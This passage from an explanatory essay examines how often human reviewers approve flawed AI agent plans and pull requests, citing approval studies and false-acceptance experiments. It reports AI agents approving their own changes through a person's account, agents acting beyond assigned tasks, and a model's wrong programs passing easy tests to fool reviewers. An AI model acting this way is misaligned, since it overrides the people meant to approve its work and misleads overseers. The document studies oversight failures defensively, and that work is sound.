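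People approve most of what AI agents propose, but the approval rate varies widely with what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action, but only 61% of its plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024), a study at the software company Atlassian, reports that engineers approved 433 of 527 coding plans (82%). Only 56 of those plans led to code that the company merged into its main codebase.

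AI agents propose code changes, called pull requests, on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that project maintainers merged 71.5% of 33,596 such pull requests. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Just over half of those merged went in without further changes.

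None of these figures gives the false acceptance rate. In the illustration above, training raised approval from 55% to 64% while approved plans became less reliable. Approval would also have reached 64% if false acceptance had stayed at 29.6% and the share of sound plans had risen to 68%. In that case, an approved plan would have had an 85% chance of being sound. The hospital couldn't tell from its approval rate which of the two had happened.

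Rejections are also ambiguous. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Others were duplicates or had gone stale, and a third had no visible reason for rejection. A planner trained on such rejections would learn partly from those caused by timing.

Sometimes a recorded approval reflects no person's decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied his own financial technology startup, which required someone other than the author to approve each change. For 71 of 263 merges (27%), the only approval was one an AI agent submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which.

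A change's record after merging is better evidence than a reviewer's approval, though it is incomplete. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. The odds were 1.62 times those for merged human pull requests in the same projects. These figures leave out flaws that nobody noticed in that time. Comparisons with human code also depend on the method used. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) reported that agents' code needed corrections at a 46% higher rate than human code. Using other data, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that this result depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each later change.

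### Measuring false acceptance

Two experiments in 2026 measured false acceptance in people supervising AI agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the testers approved 97% of safe commands, which is the rate at which users approve requests in general, an approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by only 1.1. Anthropic published this result to promote its automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Still, the drop in refusals suggests that a reviewer's approvals late in a session should count for less than her early ones.

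In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of its actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others, so they were 2.3 times as likely to approve a necessary action. That ratio ranged from 1.1 for an uninvited call to the airport, which they approved 88% of the time, to 4.6 for a public post about the user's travels, which they approved 21% of the time. The hospital would likewise need separate rates for different flaws, because a reviewer who always notices a missing backup may almost never notice a problem with an allergy format.

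To measure how often its own reviewers accept flawed plans, the hospital could take a random sample of the trained planner's plans, run them all on a test copy of its records, and see which of the flawed ones the reviewers had accepted. The sample has to include rejected plans, because running only the approved ones would show how many of those were flawed but not how many flawed plans the reviewers had caught. With 100 flawed plans in the sample, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to tell 30% from 48%.

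Planting flaws in sound plans is an easier way to measure how many flaws reviewers catch, but it probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Training has already rid the planner's own plans of many flaws that reviewers would catch, whereas someone planting flaws will include some obvious ones. For the same reason, a catch rate measured before training is a poor guide to how well reviewers will do afterwards.

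Developers should also keep some reviewers and some criteria out of training. New reviewers alone may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had no part in training the programming model, but its wrong programs still fooled them by passing the same kind of easy test. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's checker, it withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. The strengthened checker later caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed. This is better evidence of improvement than a good result on the attacks Anthropic used to strengthen it.

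How often reviewers approve flawed plans also depends on their working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, flagging low-quality approvals and removing incentives to approve by default.

### When approval isn't enough

How sure the hospital needs to be that a plan is sound depends on what is at stake. If a sound plan has benefit $B$ and a flawed one does harm $L$, carrying out the plan is better than doing nothing only when its chance of being sound is above $L/(L+B)$. If losing allergy data is ten times as bad as a successful migration is good, that chance must be above about 91%. In the illustration, after training, a plan with one approval has a 62.5% chance of being sound and a plan with two independent approvals has a 74% chance, so neither is enough.

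A trial run on a test copy can add much more. Suppose, using invented rates, that 95% of sound plans pass the trial and only 10% of flawed ones do. Passing then multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by 9.5, which raises the probability that an approved plan is sound from 62.5% to 94%. This assumes the trial catches flaws whether or not the reviewer could have seen them.

The hospital could then migrate one ward before the rest. Atlassian introduced its planning agent similarly, first to 45 engineers, then to 260, then to 2,600. If pharmacists compare the allergies of 300 randomly chosen patients in the old and new systems and find no losses, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of patients are affected. But if a fault affects only one patient in a thousand, such as those whose records the retired doctor entered, this check would miss it about 74% of the time. The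 hospital should therefore keep the old system readable for some time after the migration.
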